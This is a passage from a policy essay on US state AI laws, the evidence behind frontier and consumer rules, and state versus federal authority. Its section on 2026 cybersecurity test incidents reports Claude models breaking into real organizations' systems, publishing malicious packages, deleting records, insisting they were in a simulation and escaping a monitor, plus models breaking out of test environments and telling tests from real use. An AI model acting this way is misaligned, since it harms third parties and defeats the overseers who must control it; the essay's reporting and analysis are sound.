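Now suppose Tally trained its tool on the records of past drivers, nearly all of them men, and the tool ranks women lower although nobody intended it to. The states treat this case very differently.

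In Texas, TRAIGA forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Under the act, a disparate impact, meaning a worse result for one group, is not enough by itself to show intent, so Juniper and Tally would probably not violate it. Ordinary employment discrimination law would still apply. Intent is also very hard to prove against a company that bought a tool and never looked into how it worked, so the Texas rule gives companies little reason to test for bias. The act covers developers and deployers of any size, with exceptions for insurers and for federally insured banks that comply with banking law.

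An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups in hiring, promotion or dismissal. Juniper could therefore break this rule without intending to discriminate. The employer is responsible even if the vendor caused the problem and the employer had no way to detect it. The amendment also requires employers to tell workers and applicants that they use AI for these purposes.

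California's privacy regulations cover hiring tools and take effect on the same day as Colorado's act. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two. The California regulations apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as roughly $28 million in annual revenue, and only where software substantially replaces human decision-making. A tool would fall outside them if a recruiter understood every score, weighed the other evidence and had the authority to disagree. The same tool could still fall under Colorado's act, which includes software that guides or assists a decision if it affects the outcome.

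A California employer covered by the rules must let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal it to a human. An employer is exempt if it uses the tool solely to assess whether someone can do the job, but only if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Employers that rely on this exception therefore have a reason to test their software that they do not have under TRAIGA.

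Under SB 26-189, the bias would not in itself be a violation. Dana would seek a remedy under Colorado's older discrimination law, and a court would divide the fault between Tally and Juniper. The act also voids contract terms that would make one company cover another's liability for the other's own discriminatory conduct, so Tally could not shift its share onto Juniper by contract.

### Chatbots, AI-made media and training data

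The disclosure laws vary more than the discrimination laws do. Some require that users be told they are talking to a machine, some let people identify synthetic media, and one requires disclosure of what went into a model. California has passed an act of each type, while Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act (SB 1297) covers only chatbots.

| Law | Who must comply | Trigger | Main duty | Main exemptions |
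|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, from January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | Offering a chatbot that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Disclose that it is AI; have a protocol on suicide; protect known minors | Customer service bots, limited game characters, simple voice assistants |
| Idaho SB 1297, from July 2027 | Operators of conversational AI | Offering the public a service that primarily simulates human conversation | Much the same, with more rules on minors | Nine kinds of service, including business tools and single-topic bots |
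| California SB 942, from August 2026 | Makers of generative AI systems with over 1 million monthly users | Making image, video or audio generation available to the public | Mark the output and offer a free detection tool | Text; games, films and television without user-generated content |
| California AB 2013, from January 2026 | Developers of generative AI, including those who substantially modify it | Making a system available to Californians | Publish a summary of the training data | Systems solely for security or flying aircraft; defence systems for federal bodies |

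Both chatbot laws require operators to disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was. Operators must also have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. For users the operator knows to be minors, California requires a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break. The Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1297* (2026) lets operators choose between a permanent on-screen disclaimer and a notice at the start of each session and every three hours.

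Idaho's law regulates the design of the product more closely. If a chatbot operator knows or is reasonably certain that an account holder is a minor, it may not offer rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep the child engaged. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be sentient, simulating emotional dependence or playing out an adult-minor romance. For users of any age, an operator may not knowingly program a chatbot to state explicitly that it provides professional mental health care.

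The exclusions make these rules less strict than they sound. Idaho's act does not cover a chatbot that is a feature of another app, unless that app is itself a conversational AI service. A teenager who confides in a chatbot built into a social network might therefore lack the protection the act would provide in a separate chatbot app. The act also excludes services open only to people with a "commercial agreement" or similar business arrangement with the operator. The Idaho Legislature probably had corporate customers in mind, but the operator of a companion app available only to paying subscribers might try to use this exclusion.

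Idaho's basic definition, however, is broader than California's because it does not require the chatbot to be able to sustain a relationship. The Idaho act could therefore cover a general-purpose assistant whether or not it counts as a companion. Colorado also has a separate chatbot law, HB 26-1263, which starts in January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026).

Both chatbot acts regulate the operator, whether or not it trained the model. Under Idaho's act, a model's developer is explicitly not liable when a third party runs the service. If Northgate ran its own public chatbot, it would owe every duty in the Idaho act. If it sold the same model to a companion chatbot start-up, the start-up would owe them all instead, even though Northgate's training had largely shaped how the model responds to a suicidal teenager.

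SB 942 requires the company that makes a generative system to embed hidden information in the images, video and audio the system creates. This information must include the company's name, the system used and the time of creation. The company must also let users add a visible label and provide a free tool that anyone can use to check whether content came from its system. If the company licenses the system, it must require the licensee to keep the system's ability to embed the hidden information, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has removed that ability.

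The threshold of a million monthly users measures the size of the audience rather than the size of the model. The law would therefore cover a cheap image generator that became popular, but not a far more powerful one with a few thousand professional users. That makes sense for a law about public deception, since the harm grows with the number of fakes in circulation, but it does nothing about a forger who uses an obscure tool that leaves no marks.

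AB 2013 comes closest to frontier law in whom it regulates. It applies to anyone who designs, produces or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use, if the system was released since the start of 2022. The developer must publish a summary of its training data on its website. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain personal information or copyrighted works, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected them. The act has no threshold for computing power, revenue or users, and fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification. A company like Harrow, which is not covered by the frontier laws because it adapted another laboratory's model, would have to document its fine-tuning data if it offered the result to the public.

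AB 2013 and SB 942 regulate the makers of AI systems, so a legislature cannot separate frontier safety rules from consumer harm rules simply by applying the first to developers and the second to deployers. OpenAI must publish a safety framework under SB 53 and a training data summary under AB 2013, and both documents may describe the same model. The summary helps authors and ordinary people find out whether a developer used their work or personal details. A federal bill that preempted state laws on "AI development" could cover both SB 53 and AB 2013, while one limited to catastrophic risk would leave AB 2013 in force.

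## What evidence supports each class of rule

Legislators can base consumer harm laws on evidence from victims, complaints and experiments, but for frontier safety laws they rely mostly on tests of models that have never caused a catastrophe. This gap in evidence has narrowed since California debated SB 1047 in 2024. In 2026 several models broke into real organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests, while some of the best-known counts of consumer harm proved hard to interpret.

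### Capability tests and what they leave out

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous. Testers might ask the model virology questions that specialists find hard, or tell it to break into a copy of a company's network. Developers publish many of the results in a system card, a document released with a new model.

Several system cards from 2025 reported that models were close to having dangerous capabilities. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, collected the findings. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, and the company wrote in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google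 found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks. These models are now more than a year old, and developers have since released stronger ones.

A test score measures knowledge, but a person who wants to release a pathogen also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that models can already guide a motivated user in developing a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, is less certain because it finds it difficult to assess how far material barriers still hold people back. Nobody can settle the question with a full experiment, because that would mean helping volunteers make a weapon.

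Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. SB 53 similarly excludes information that people could find without AI. But a test score does not measure marginal risk, because that would require comparing people who have the model with people who have only a search engine.

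Evaluations can also overstate or understate a model's capabilities. Bengio and colleagues warn that test results often overstate how useful a model is in practice. They also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability. Outsiders have another reason for caution because the developer usually writes the system card and chooses what to include.

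The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger because attackers already use the models. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. In November 2025, Anthropic said it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith 2025, *Fortune*). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven kinds of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations and biological misuse. Such reports are good evidence that people try to misuse models, but much weaker evidence of how many attempts go unnoticed or how much damage a model adds.

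### The cybersecurity test incidents of 2026

The most informative new evidence came from accidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Each began as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must retrieve secret information from a target computer. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. They also ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, which is standard for such tests.

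| Model | What it did | How it treated the evidence that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software and used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Accepted that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target |
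| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated organizations' accounts | Concluded that it was on a replica of the internet, then stopped when it realized its mistake |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |

The Mythos 5 case worried Anthropic most. The model needed an email address to register with PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, so that it could upload a package. It tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. It published three versions of a malicious package, which 15 systems installed. One of those systems leaked the credentials that the model used to enter the database.

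Anthropic's researchers tested whether the model really took its environment for a simulation by restarting the run from various points and changing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly to complete its task. In July the company had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but it now considers that assessment too confident.

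The company then built a simulated version of the exercise. In it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The models took these actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. This time they were correct, so the rates may not carry over to real systems.

For frontier laws, the most troubling finding may be that Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Its first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four. A second search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar severity. A developer can therefore report its tests honestly and completely but still omit a serious problem that the tests didn't find.

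The incidents are also easy to overstate. The models were told to attack something in the exercises, and nothing Anthropic describes came close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic found no sign that the models hid their actions or pursued goals beyond the exercise, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The filters in another model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three cases Anthropic studied in depth. But one of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated.

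Similar cases elsewhere make a single faulty exercise a weaker explanation. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on August 4. The institute's testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorized actions.

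On the published facts, SB 53 would probably not have required Anthropic to report its four incidents, because the company described no injuries and found no attempt to evade its oversight. The public learned of the incidents because the company chose to publish them. A law meant to gather evidence about catastrophes would gather more if it also required companies to report serious near misses.

### What four years without a catastrophe can show

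No AI catastrophe of the kind that frontier laws describe has occurred in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A short calculation shows that this record rules out little.

Suppose catastrophes occur independently, at a constant average rate of λ a year. The probability of none in T years is then e^(−λT). The usual 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a record this clean would have had only a 5 percent chance of occurring. For four years:

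e^(−4λ) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) ÷ 4 ≈ 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75

The record is therefore compatible with any rate up to about 0.75 catastrophes a year. After T years without a catastrophe, this upper bound is about 3 ÷ T a year, so it would take 300 such years to lower it to one catastrophe a century.

| True average rate | Chance of four clean years |
|---|---|
| Three every four years | 5% |
| One every 10 years | 67% |
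| One every 100 years | 96% |
| One every 1,000 years | 99.6% |

The bound of 0.75 a year should not be read as a forecast, because it would be a very pessimistic one. The calculation is useful because it shows how little the record helps in choosing between the rates that people actually argue about. Someone who once thought that rates of one catastrophe a decade and one a century were equally likely should now give the lower rate a 59 percent probability. Any firmer view has to rest on other evidence, such as capability tests or the history of terrorism and industrial accidents.

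Assuming a constant rate probably makes the record look more reassuring than it is, because models have become far more capable since 2022. If only models from the past year could cause a catastrophe, the relevant record is one year long and the bound rises to three a year. Better safeguards may have reduced the true rate, but the clean record can't confirm that.

Near misses help investigators estimate the rate of catastrophes, which equals the rate of near misses multiplied by the chance that each one escalates. Suppose incidents like Anthropic's happen four times a year. The expected rate is one catastrophe every 2,500 years if one incident in 10,000 escalates, but one every 25 years if one in 100 does. Nobody knows the chance of escalation, but investigators can at least examine what stopped each incident and how easily that barrier could have failed.

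An event that just meets SB 53's $1 billion threshold and happens once a century costs an average of $10 million a year. Much of the case for frontier laws therefore depends on events far above the threshold, which are also the hardest to estimate.

Because catastrophes are rare, a frontier law is also hard to evaluate after it takes effect. Suppose a law cut the average rate of catastrophes from one every ten years to one every twenty. The chance of a decade without one would rise from 37 to 61 percent. If such a decade followed, the data could not settle whether supporters were right to credit the law or opponents were right that the danger had never existed.

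### Counting AI-generated sexual images

Regulators have much more evidence about harms that people report thousands of times a year than about catastrophes. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity whose analysts assess suspected images of child sexual abuse. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* records 449,298 confirmed images in 2025, of which 4,586, or 1 percent, were AI-generated. If each image were an independent event, random variation would change the AI-generated count by only about 3 percent either way. One person may generate a large set at once, so the uncertainty is greater than that, but it is still tiny compared with the uncertainty about catastrophes.

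Trends are harder to establish. IWF found 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up 14 percent from 2024 (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). Videos rose from 13 to 3,440 over the same period, according to CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* (2026). If the figures are comparable, still images must have fallen by about a third. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

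These figures cover what the analysts find and recognize, which may differ from what offenders make. AI images used to look polished, but by 2025 IWF's analysts were also seeing grainy, badly lit ones that resembled ordinary photographs. Analysts may therefore now be counting some AI images as real.

American figures are less settled. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which receives reports of child sexual exploitation from companies and the public. Reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. For 2025, one version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 1.5 million and another gives more than 400,000. Almost all of the difference comes from 1.1 million reports by Amazon AI Services that contained no actionable information. Reports rose about twenty-twofold or about sixfold from 2024 to 2025, depending on the version.

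Even the lower total combines very different events:

| What the 2025 reports described | Reports |
|---|---|
| AI involved, but in an unknown way | More than 200,000 |
| Users altering or engaging with an abuse file without a text prompt | More than 145,000 |
| Users uploading a file and writing prompts to try to generate abuse images | More than 30,000 |
| Abuse images that companies identified in training data | More than 12,000 |
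| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse images | More than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | More than 3,000 |

Fewer than 2 percent of the reports clearly indicate that a user generated or possessed AI-made abuse images. For scale, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts 21.3 million CyberTipline reports of all kinds in 2025. Companies also label AI material poorly. From 2023 to 2025 they marked about 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while NCMEC staff marked more than 158,000. Even so, the harm is real. NCMEC knows of more than 275 direct victims of AI-made abuse images identified in 2024 and 2025 alone.

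Reports from victims avoid some of these problems. Report Remove, a British service, lets people under 18 report sexual images of themselves. The service received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to ESCB, an English child safeguarding board. The monthly rate more than doubled, which is too large an increase to be chance, though growing awareness of the service might explain part of it. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* adds that some of the images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

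Surveys can also reach victims who never complain. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2 percent said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. Surveys still miss people who don't know that such images of them exist. In the same report, Bengio and colleagues call the evidence of harm from AI-generated media robust but say that data on its prevalence and severity are limited. Both can be true because researchers can be certain that a harm occurs without knowing how often.

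### Testing hiring software and AI labels

Researchers can test hiring software for sex bias by submitting the same résumé under a man's name and a woman's name. Suppose they test 1,000 résumés this way on the tool from Tally, the invented vendor in the earlier hiring example. The tool shortlists both versions of 80 résumés, only the man's version of 40, and only the woman's version of 10. If the tool ignored sex, the 50 résumés with mixed results should split about evenly. Chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 40 to 10 less than once in 10,000 tests. A second set of names could test for racial bias.

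A matched test of this kind is stronger evidence than a capability evaluation because it comes much closer to the harm itself. Tally's customers run the same software on the same sort of document, so the testers don't have to guess about missing materials or skills. But a result for one tool and one job may not hold for others, and the test stops before a recruiter sees the list. Recruiters may not correct the software's mistakes, because Bengio and colleagues describe early evidence of "automation bias", a tendency to trust AI output without enough scrutiny.

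Ordinary hiring records reveal much less. Suppose women make up half of the 200 applicants to Juniper, the haulage company, but only 7 of the 20 people on its shortlist. A fair tool would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time, so Dana could prove little from it, and Juniper might see no reason to worry. If 50 of Tally's customers had the same result, their combined shortlists would contain 650 men and 350 women, and chance would no longer plausibly explain the gap. Tally is the company best placed to see that pattern, if its customers share their data.

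Laws on AI labels rest on weaker evidence. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which warning labels raised participants' accuracy at identifying AI-generated videos from 10.7 to 21.6 percent, so most people still failed to identify them.

Voters might also accept that a video is synthetic and still think worse of the candidate in it. To measure a label's effect on belief, researchers would show the same video to two randomly assigned groups, one with a label and one without, and then ask both about the candidate. The study of warning labels did not do that. Other experiments show that AI can change beliefs. In one that Bengio and colleagues report, people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions shifted by 17 percentage points after they interacted with AI systems, against 9 points after they interacted with other people. This does not establish whether a label would reduce such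 an effect. A label also can't do much for the subject of a sexual deepfake, who suffers even if every viewer knows that it is fake.

The use of companion chatbots is better documented than any harm they cause. Bengio and colleagues report that the apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show increased loneliness and reduced social contact. This pattern alone does not establish that the apps cause loneliness, because lonely people may also be more likely to use them. Lawsuits describe much graver individual cases, but these are not a random sample of users, so they can't be used to estimate how often such harm occurs.

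### Acting before the evidence is complete

The California Assembly committee that examined SB 53 weighed the danger of acting too early against that of waiting too long. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" in a report that makes no policy recommendations. Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence-based policy should not depend on observed harm alone. People could predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without watching one explode, and governments can likewise predict harm from AI using simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with earlier technologies.

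One comparison that Bommasani and colleagues make resembles the incidents of 2026. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a program meant to count the computers on the internet. It spread out of his control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of connected machines within a day. A court convicted Morris, but policymakers left the underlying weaknesses in place, and those became much harder to fix as the internet grew. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should build in safety before a technology's basic design becomes fixed.

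Bommasani and colleagues also discuss tobacco and oil companies, whose own research had confirmed dangers that the companies publicly disputed. These examples are limited because they include only warnings that proved correct. A fair test of early action would also include technologies that people feared but that turned out to be fairly harmless. Bommasani and colleagues also caution that AI companies may not have the same motives or follow the same path.

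The tobacco and oil cases do support a narrower conclusion, that outsiders could not judge the danger well because companies held evidence that nobody else had. Disclosure would have been useful even if that evidence had been reassuring. This supports publication duties like those in SB 53 better than a release ban like the one in SB 1047. It applies to consumer products as much as to frontier models, since the harm from smoking was very common.

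### Whether different evidence justifies separate rules

These differences give some support to the argument that catastrophes and frequent harms call for different legal tools. With a frequent harm, a legislature can set a rule, count the results and adjust the rule. If Report Remove would otherwise receive about 840 reports of suspected fakes a year and a new law cut that number by a fifth, the fall would be about four times the usual margin for random variation, and officials could see it within a year. The same proportional cut in catastrophes would probably not be visible within a lifetime.

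But regulators can use evidence of a frequent harm to adjust rules only if someone measures the harm consistently. Amazon's reports changed the American total for reported AI-related abuse by more than a million, but nobody could infer from them that abuse itself had changed by nearly that much. Biased hiring software could affect thousands of people, each of whom sees only one unexplained rejection. In such cases the law first has to require data collection, much as frontier laws try to do.

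Colorado has moved in the opposite direction by dropping the impact assessments and discrimination reports that its repealed act would have required. If poor evidence justifies safety frameworks for frontier developers, it also justifies requiring vendors like Tally to run matched tests, which would probably cost far less than evaluating a frontier model.

The evidence also changes faster than statutes do. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues, following the first *International AI Safety Report*, listed bias and sexual deepfakes among the risks with established evidence of harm. They put AI-enabled hacking in a category with weaker evidence, along with biological attacks and loss of control. Eight months later, Bengio and colleagues listed both cybersecurity vulnerabilities and AI-generated media as risks with robust evidence. A statute that had classified risks by the strength of their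 evidence in June 2025 would already have been out of date.

Direct observation also lets regulators base some frontier rules on outcomes. A regulator could, for instance, require each new model to take harmful actions less often in a simulated break-in than the previous model did, as Mythos 5.1 did compared with Mythos 5. A developer might train its models to pass that exercise, so the regulator would need new tests that the developer had not seen. No comparable measure exists for a biological attack, because a safe test can cover only parts of the process.

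The evidence therefore supports different rules for different harms, but these differences only partly match the two classes of law. Repeated testing before use suits rules on both cyberattacks by models and biased hiring software, while rules on sexual deepfakes can require removal after a complaint. For biological attacks, regulators still depend largely on what developers find and disclose. These differences give little guidance on who should make the rules, because a state and a federal agency could learn equally well from the same test.

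## State and federal authority over each class

The debate over who should make the rules is mostly about geography and expertise. The usual proposal is for the federal government to regulate frontier safety and for the states to regulate consumer harm.

### The case for national frontier rules

State legislators answer only to their own residents, so they may undervalue protection that mainly benefits people in other states. If someone used a frontier model to start an epidemic in Chicago, most of the victims might live outside Illinois. California, with about 12 percent of the country's population, would get roughly that share of the benefit from preventing a nationwide disaster, but companies based there bear much of the cost of its rules. Illinois legislators have the opposite incentive, because no leading frontier developer has its headquarters in their state and heavy duties would cost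 the local economy little. Illinois did go further than California by requiring audits, but three states are too few to establish a pattern.

National security is also a federal job. Officials may need classified intelligence to judge whether a model would help a terrorist group, and states can't control exports or negotiate arms agreements. In its March 2026 legislative framework, the White House called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications". Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* quotes this passage but criticizes the framework.

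States are short of technical staff too, and Bullock cites this in arguing for federal legislation now. AI might have extremely serious effects on national security within ten years, and possibly within two. The country would then need complex regulation, which only federal agencies have the money, expertise and constitutional standing to carry out. No agency can build that capacity within months, so Congress should start before a crisis. On this view even modest duties are useful practice, because officials who have spent three years reading safety frameworks and licensing auditors would be better prepared to run a stricter system.

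The argument depends on officials wanting to learn. Bullock concedes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns, but thinks the legal powers are worth having in case events change minds. The argument also supports adding federal rules better than it supports removing state ones, because a federal office could gain the same experience while California kept enforcing SB 53. Bullock himself opposes sweeping preemption.

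### The case for state consumer rules

States have long used their police power to deal with fraud, unfair landlords and threats to children, which are the subjects of most consumer harm laws. Even the White House framework acknowledges this power, as Just Security notes, though it would largely limit states to generally applicable laws.

State officials are also closer to the people harmed. Dana, the driver whose licence a hiring tool misread, could complain to an Attorney General who already deals with Colorado's employers and civil rights law. A federal agency responsible for 340 million people is unlikely to give a single case like this much attention.

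States can also try different rules at the same time. Just Security counts nearly 100 AI measures in 38 states. Texas, Illinois, Colorado and California each have a different rule for hiring software. Nobody yet knows which approach works best, so a single national rule chosen today would be partly a guess. But trying different rules is only useful if someone compares the results, and Colorado has repealed the assessments that would have supplied much of the data.

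Bullock argues from history that nobody can settle the division of authority early in a technology's life. When electricity could travel only a few miles, cities regulated it. States began to take over in 1907. In 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on interstate sales, Congress gave a federal commission authority over wholesale power sold across state lines and left retail sales to the states. In 1978, Congress barred states from regulating airline rates, routes and services, but state laws on damaged luggage and airport zoning survived. In both industries, the federal and state governments ended up regulating different tasks.

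### Where both arguments overreach

A companion chatbot is as much an interstate product as a frontier model. A company in California may offer it to teenagers in all 50 states and run it on computers in three of them. If interstate sale alone made a subject federal, chatbots, image generators and hiring software would all fall to Congress, leaving the states very little to regulate. Just Security argues, in response to the White House, that interstate reach explains why Congress may regulate AI but not why states would be barred from doing so.

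A narrower version of the argument depends on whether a company can confine its compliance to one state, but this test doesn't separate frontier safety laws from consumer harm laws. An operator can easily show a break reminder to children in California and not to children in Nevada. It can't sensibly train 50 versions of a model, so a state rule about training in effect applies nationally. Among the frontier safety laws, SB 53's publication duties put little pressure on the rest of the country, because a company writes one framework that anyone can read. SB 1047's release ban would have had a much wider effect, since a developer shut out of California might well have withheld its model everywhere. On the consumer side, Idaho's limits on simulated emotional dependence might require an operator to retrain its chatbot, which would change the product for users in other states.

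Complaints about a patchwork of rules fit consumer law better than frontier law. President Trump wrote in his December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), that 50 different regimes make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". But the heaviest frontier duties apply only to very large companies, and the three frontier acts are so similar that a developer meeting the strictest reporting deadline will normally meet the others. Tally, the hiring software vendor with 12 employees, has a harder task because its customers need to avoid discriminatory intent in Texas and discriminatory effects in Illinois, and California and Colorado have different tests for which tools are covered.

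The national security argument is stronger, but it applies to only part of frontier regulation. A state agency may lack the expertise to judge whether a virology test result is alarming, but it needs much less expertise to check whether a company published its framework and sent its quarterly summaries.

The argument for leaving consumer rules to the states is also overstated. A fake nude can spread across the country in an hour, and the platforms that host it operate nationally, so the federal 48-hour removal duty makes more sense than 50 separate deadlines. Federal prosecutors are also taking more interest in AI misuse. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that the department formed a task force in November 2026 to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. Relying on state law also leaves some people without protection,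 such as a teenager in a state with no chatbot law.

The main practical objection to national frontier rules is that Congress hasn't passed any, while governors in California, New York and Illinois signed frontier acts within ten months of each other. Until a federal system exists, even people who would prefer one have to choose between state rules and no rules. The states have also been a testing ground for Congress. Some transparency provisions in a 2026 federal bill come almost word for word from SB 53, as Bullock points out.

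The cross-border argument supports a federal floor. If states will regulate too little because people elsewhere bear most of the harm, a national minimum corrects that. Supporters of a federal ceiling have to show instead that states will regulate too much.

### State laws and interstate commerce

Until Congress preempts state AI laws, the main limits on them come from the Constitution. It gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that states may not unduly obstruct that commerce, even when Congress has not legislated. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

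In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the leading recent case, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California ban on selling pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. California imports almost all its pork, so farmers in other states bore nearly all the cost. The producers didn't claim that California was favouring its own farmers, which would have been the strongest kind of case. They argued that a state may not pass a law that in practice controls how businesses operate elsewhere, and all nine justices refused to adopt that as a general rule.

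The producers also relied on a balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a court strikes down an even-handed state law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. They lost this argument too, by five votes to four, but the majority split over the reasons. Some justices thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral concerns, while others thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden. Six justices accepted that courts may still apply *Pike*, but a challenger will find it hard to win under that test.

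Frontier laws are more vulnerable to a challenge under *Pike* because so much of their benefit falls outside the state. Suppose the Illinois audit costs Northgate, the very large laboratory, $5 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a $10 billion disaster by one in a thousand. The expected national benefit is $10 million a year, twice the cost. But Illinois has about 4 percent of the country's population, so its share is only $400,000. A judge who accepted these numbers and counted only local benefits might find the burden excessive. After *Ross*, most judges would probably decline to make this calculation, and compliance costs are not quite the same as a burden on commerce. Colorado's rules on hiring software don't have this problem, since the people who receive the explanations are mostly in Colorado.

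Frontier laws are also vulnerable because they can regulate activity that has little connection to the state. The California pork law in *Ross* applied to sales inside California. A New York requirement to summarize the risks of a model that a company uses only in its San Francisco office has a weaker connection to New York, and *Ross* did not settle how weak that connection can be. A developer with customers and staff in New York would still have trouble arguing that the state has no connection to it.

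### Free speech challenges

If Congress passed the same rule itself, that would resolve any Commerce Clause problem but not a First Amendment problem, because the First Amendment also limits federal law.

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts use for laws that compel speech. The default is strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling state interest and narrow tailoring, and laws rarely survive it. For commercial speech, such as advertising, courts use an intermediate test that requires a substantial interest and a rule no more extensive than necessary. The most lenient test, named after the *Zauderer* case, applies to disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", and most laws pass it. Much of the litigation is therefore about which test applies.

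Election deepfake laws are the most vulnerable to legal challenge because they restrict political speech. Christopher Kohls, who publishes videos as "Mr. Reagan", and the satirical site The Babylon Bee challenged California's AB 2839, which restricted deceptive AI-generated election material in the 120 days before a vote. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez (2025) ruled for them. He accepted that deepfakes might threaten elections but said that "California cannot preemptively sterilize political content" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). Mendez also ruled against AB 2655, which required platforms to remove such material, because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. California appealed, and both sides had filed briefs by March 2026, according to HLLI's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case summary from the legal group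 representing Kohls.

Laws against sexual deepfakes have a better chance because they cover much less political speech and protect identifiable victims. A Minnesota law, HF 1606, goes further than most by banning the technology that produces the images, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect, arguing that the ban is too broad. Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the Justice Department filed in support of the company. The judge refused an injunction on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law passed to sue. The judge did not assess whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed the same day, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

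xAI's suit against AB 2013, California's law on training data summaries, matters more for frontier laws. Judge Jesus Bernal refused an injunction in March 2026 but applied the intermediate test instead of the lenient one, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare AI products. On appeal, xAI argues that "consumer curiosity" is not a good enough reason to compel speech, according to MLex (2026), a legal news service. California replies that the summaries contain facts that help customers choose between products. xAI put its case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, on November 18, and the court had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

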